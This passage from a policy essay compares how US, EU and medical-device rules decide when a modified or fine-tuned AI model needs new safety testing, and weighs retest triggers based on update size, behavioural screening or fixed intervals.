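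California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law gives no figure for "substantially", but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A developer can therefore choose a sensible rule based on the model's behaviour or a lenient one, and two companies can treat the same update differently. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

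### One fine-tuned model under these rules

Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with 1% of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. The table compares the company's duties with those the original developer would have if it had done the same fine-tuning and had signed the Code.

| Rule | A company that fine-tunes the model | The original developer |
|---|---|---|
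| EU guidelines | Not a provider, since the threshold is 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Still the provider of the same model |
| EU Code of Practice | Not covered | New assessment if the change undermines the old one |
| California's SB 53 | Apparently not covered, since it did not itself use 10²⁶ operations | New report if its own framework counts the change as substantial |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably the same as in California | Probably the same as in California |

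None of these rules requires the fine-tuning company to test the model again. The company may have weakened the model's refusals, and the original developer, which does have duties, may never learn that the modified version exists. The company could still have duties under other laws if it used the model for something like medical diagnosis or hiring.

The European rule gives an odd result for smaller models, because identical fine-tuning could make a company a provider or not depending on whether it can find out how much compute was used to train the original. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate that amount, a fixed threshold replaces the normal one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the fixed thresholds as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. If training an ordinary model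 took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, fine-tuning it with 1% of that would take 5 × 10²², which is far below the normal threshold of 1.7 × 10²⁴ but above the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²².

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, and California passed laws in 2026 on outside verifiers. An outside check could fix a weakness of SB 53 if the auditor examined the updates that the developer had decided were not substantial, as well as the reports on major releases. If audits were yearly and updates monthly, a regression could be many months old before anyone outside the developer looked for it.

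### Certified products that are allowed to change

Regulators of other products have long had to decide which changes need a new approval. Under the Common Criteria for secure computer products, this procedure is called *assurance continuity*. The maker writes an impact analysis that lists every change and its effect on the evidence behind the certificate. If the certification body agrees the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a new independent evaluation. If the changes are major, a laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse earlier evidence that still applies.

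Nobody can write a reliable analysis of this kind for a retrained language model before testing it, so almost every change to the weights would have to count as major.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes to a medical device when it approves the device itself, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress expressly authorized this in 2022, but the agency had already accepted such a plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The software guides the user in moving the probe and checks whether the image is good enough.

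Under the FDA's guidance, a plan for a product of this kind works in six steps:

1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make. It might plan to retrain the part that judges image quality on scans from more patients.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, which covers where the new data will come from, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will deliver the update to users.
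3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and explains how the tests control those risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application and can demand narrower changes or stricter tests.
5. After authorisation, the maker retrains the software and tests it on scans that it kept out of the training data. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new application, but has to keep records and tell users what changed.
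6. If the new version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker wants a change that is not on the list, it has to go back to the usual rules, which may mean a new application.

Suppose the plan requires the retrained software to recognise at least 90% of unusable images and to reject no more than 5% of usable ones. Heart specialists can label 1,000 test images as usable or unusable before the retraining starts. A version that recognises 94% of unusable images but rejects 8% of usable ones fails, even if the maker thinks it is better overall.

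Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after going on the market, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

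### What a general-purpose model lacks

Retraining Caption Guidance may alter every weight in its network, but it can still only guide a probe or judge an image, and testers can measure how well it does both. But a general-purpose model that got better at medical questions might also become more willing to help someone break into a computer, and the regulator could not work out from any list of planned changes which side effects to look for.

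A general-purpose model has no single intended use against which to weigh a loss, so a regulator would also have to decide in advance which trade-offs to allow, such as slightly less accuracy in return for less flattery. In the United States, no agency has the power to approve general-purpose models, so there is no approval to attach a plan to.

Plans could still work for two narrower cases. One is a single-purpose application, such as a hospital's tool for summarising discharge letters. The hospital could specify what a new version must achieve, but it would need a snapshot that stayed available long enough to run the protocol.

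The other case is a change that is supposed to have no effect, such as moving a snapshot to new hardware or installing a faster version of the serving software. The new version's outputs can then be compared with the old version's, which are treated as correct. A plan could allow the change if a model equality test found no difference larger than an agreed limit, and require a full investigation if it did. The limit would have to allow for harmless rounding differences, and the provider would have to test every group of servers. Anthropic's compiler fault suggests that some combinations of requests may also need separate tests.

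### Size, behaviour or the calendar

A retest trigger can depend on the size of the change, the results of a quick screening of the changed model, or the time that has passed. To compare their costs using invented but plausible figures, suppose a developer makes 50 updates a year, a full set of tests costs $1 million, and a quick screening costs $20,000. Two of the updates exceed the size threshold, and the screening flags five.

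| Trigger | Full tests | Cost per year | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 50 | $50 million | Failures that the full tests miss |
| Size of the update | 2 | $2 million | Small harmful changes |
| Screening of behaviour | 5 | $6 million | Faults the screening has no test for |
| Every six months | 2 | $2 million | Faults that appear and do harm between tests |

The argument for judging a change by its size is that size is easy to check. A company can calculate its computing use before it starts training, and a regulator can inspect the records without any expertise in language models. Small firms also know in advance that they have no new duties. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, and when a small change damages a model, the model's users bear the harm.

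Screening tests directly for what matters and can cover a new prompt or tool as easily as new weights. It costs more, and the developer usually designs the tests, sets the alarm levels and reads the results. A developer under pressure to release has reasons to set the levels high. An outside alarm such as log-probability tracking could make this harder to hide, because customers would know about a change even if the developer didn't report it. At the rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, it would lead to less than one extra investigation per service per year.

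Testing at fixed intervals is hard to evade and catches problems that don't come from an update, such as a new jailbreak or a tool that users have built around an unchanged model, but it is slow. The seven published faults in GPT-4o, Claude and Claude Code lasted 105 days in total before the developers began to fix them. A test on one randomly chosen day in every six months would have fallen during an average of 0.6 of these faults. A threshold based on training compute would have done no better on six of them, because they did not come from changes to the weights.

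Seven public faults are too few to show which of the three triggers works best, and they leave out the severe risks that legislators worry about most. A fair comparison would need results from a full test of every update. Researchers could then apply each trigger to that record and count how many full tests it would have required and how many serious regressions it would have missed.

If nearly all serious regressions followed large training runs, the record would support using the size of an update to decide when to retest. It would support screening if updates that passed the screen almost never failed the full tests afterwards. To judge fixed intervals, the researchers would also have to test unchanged models with the attacks and tools available six months later. If those models often turned out to be more dangerous than the first tests had suggested, retesting only after an update would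 be too late.
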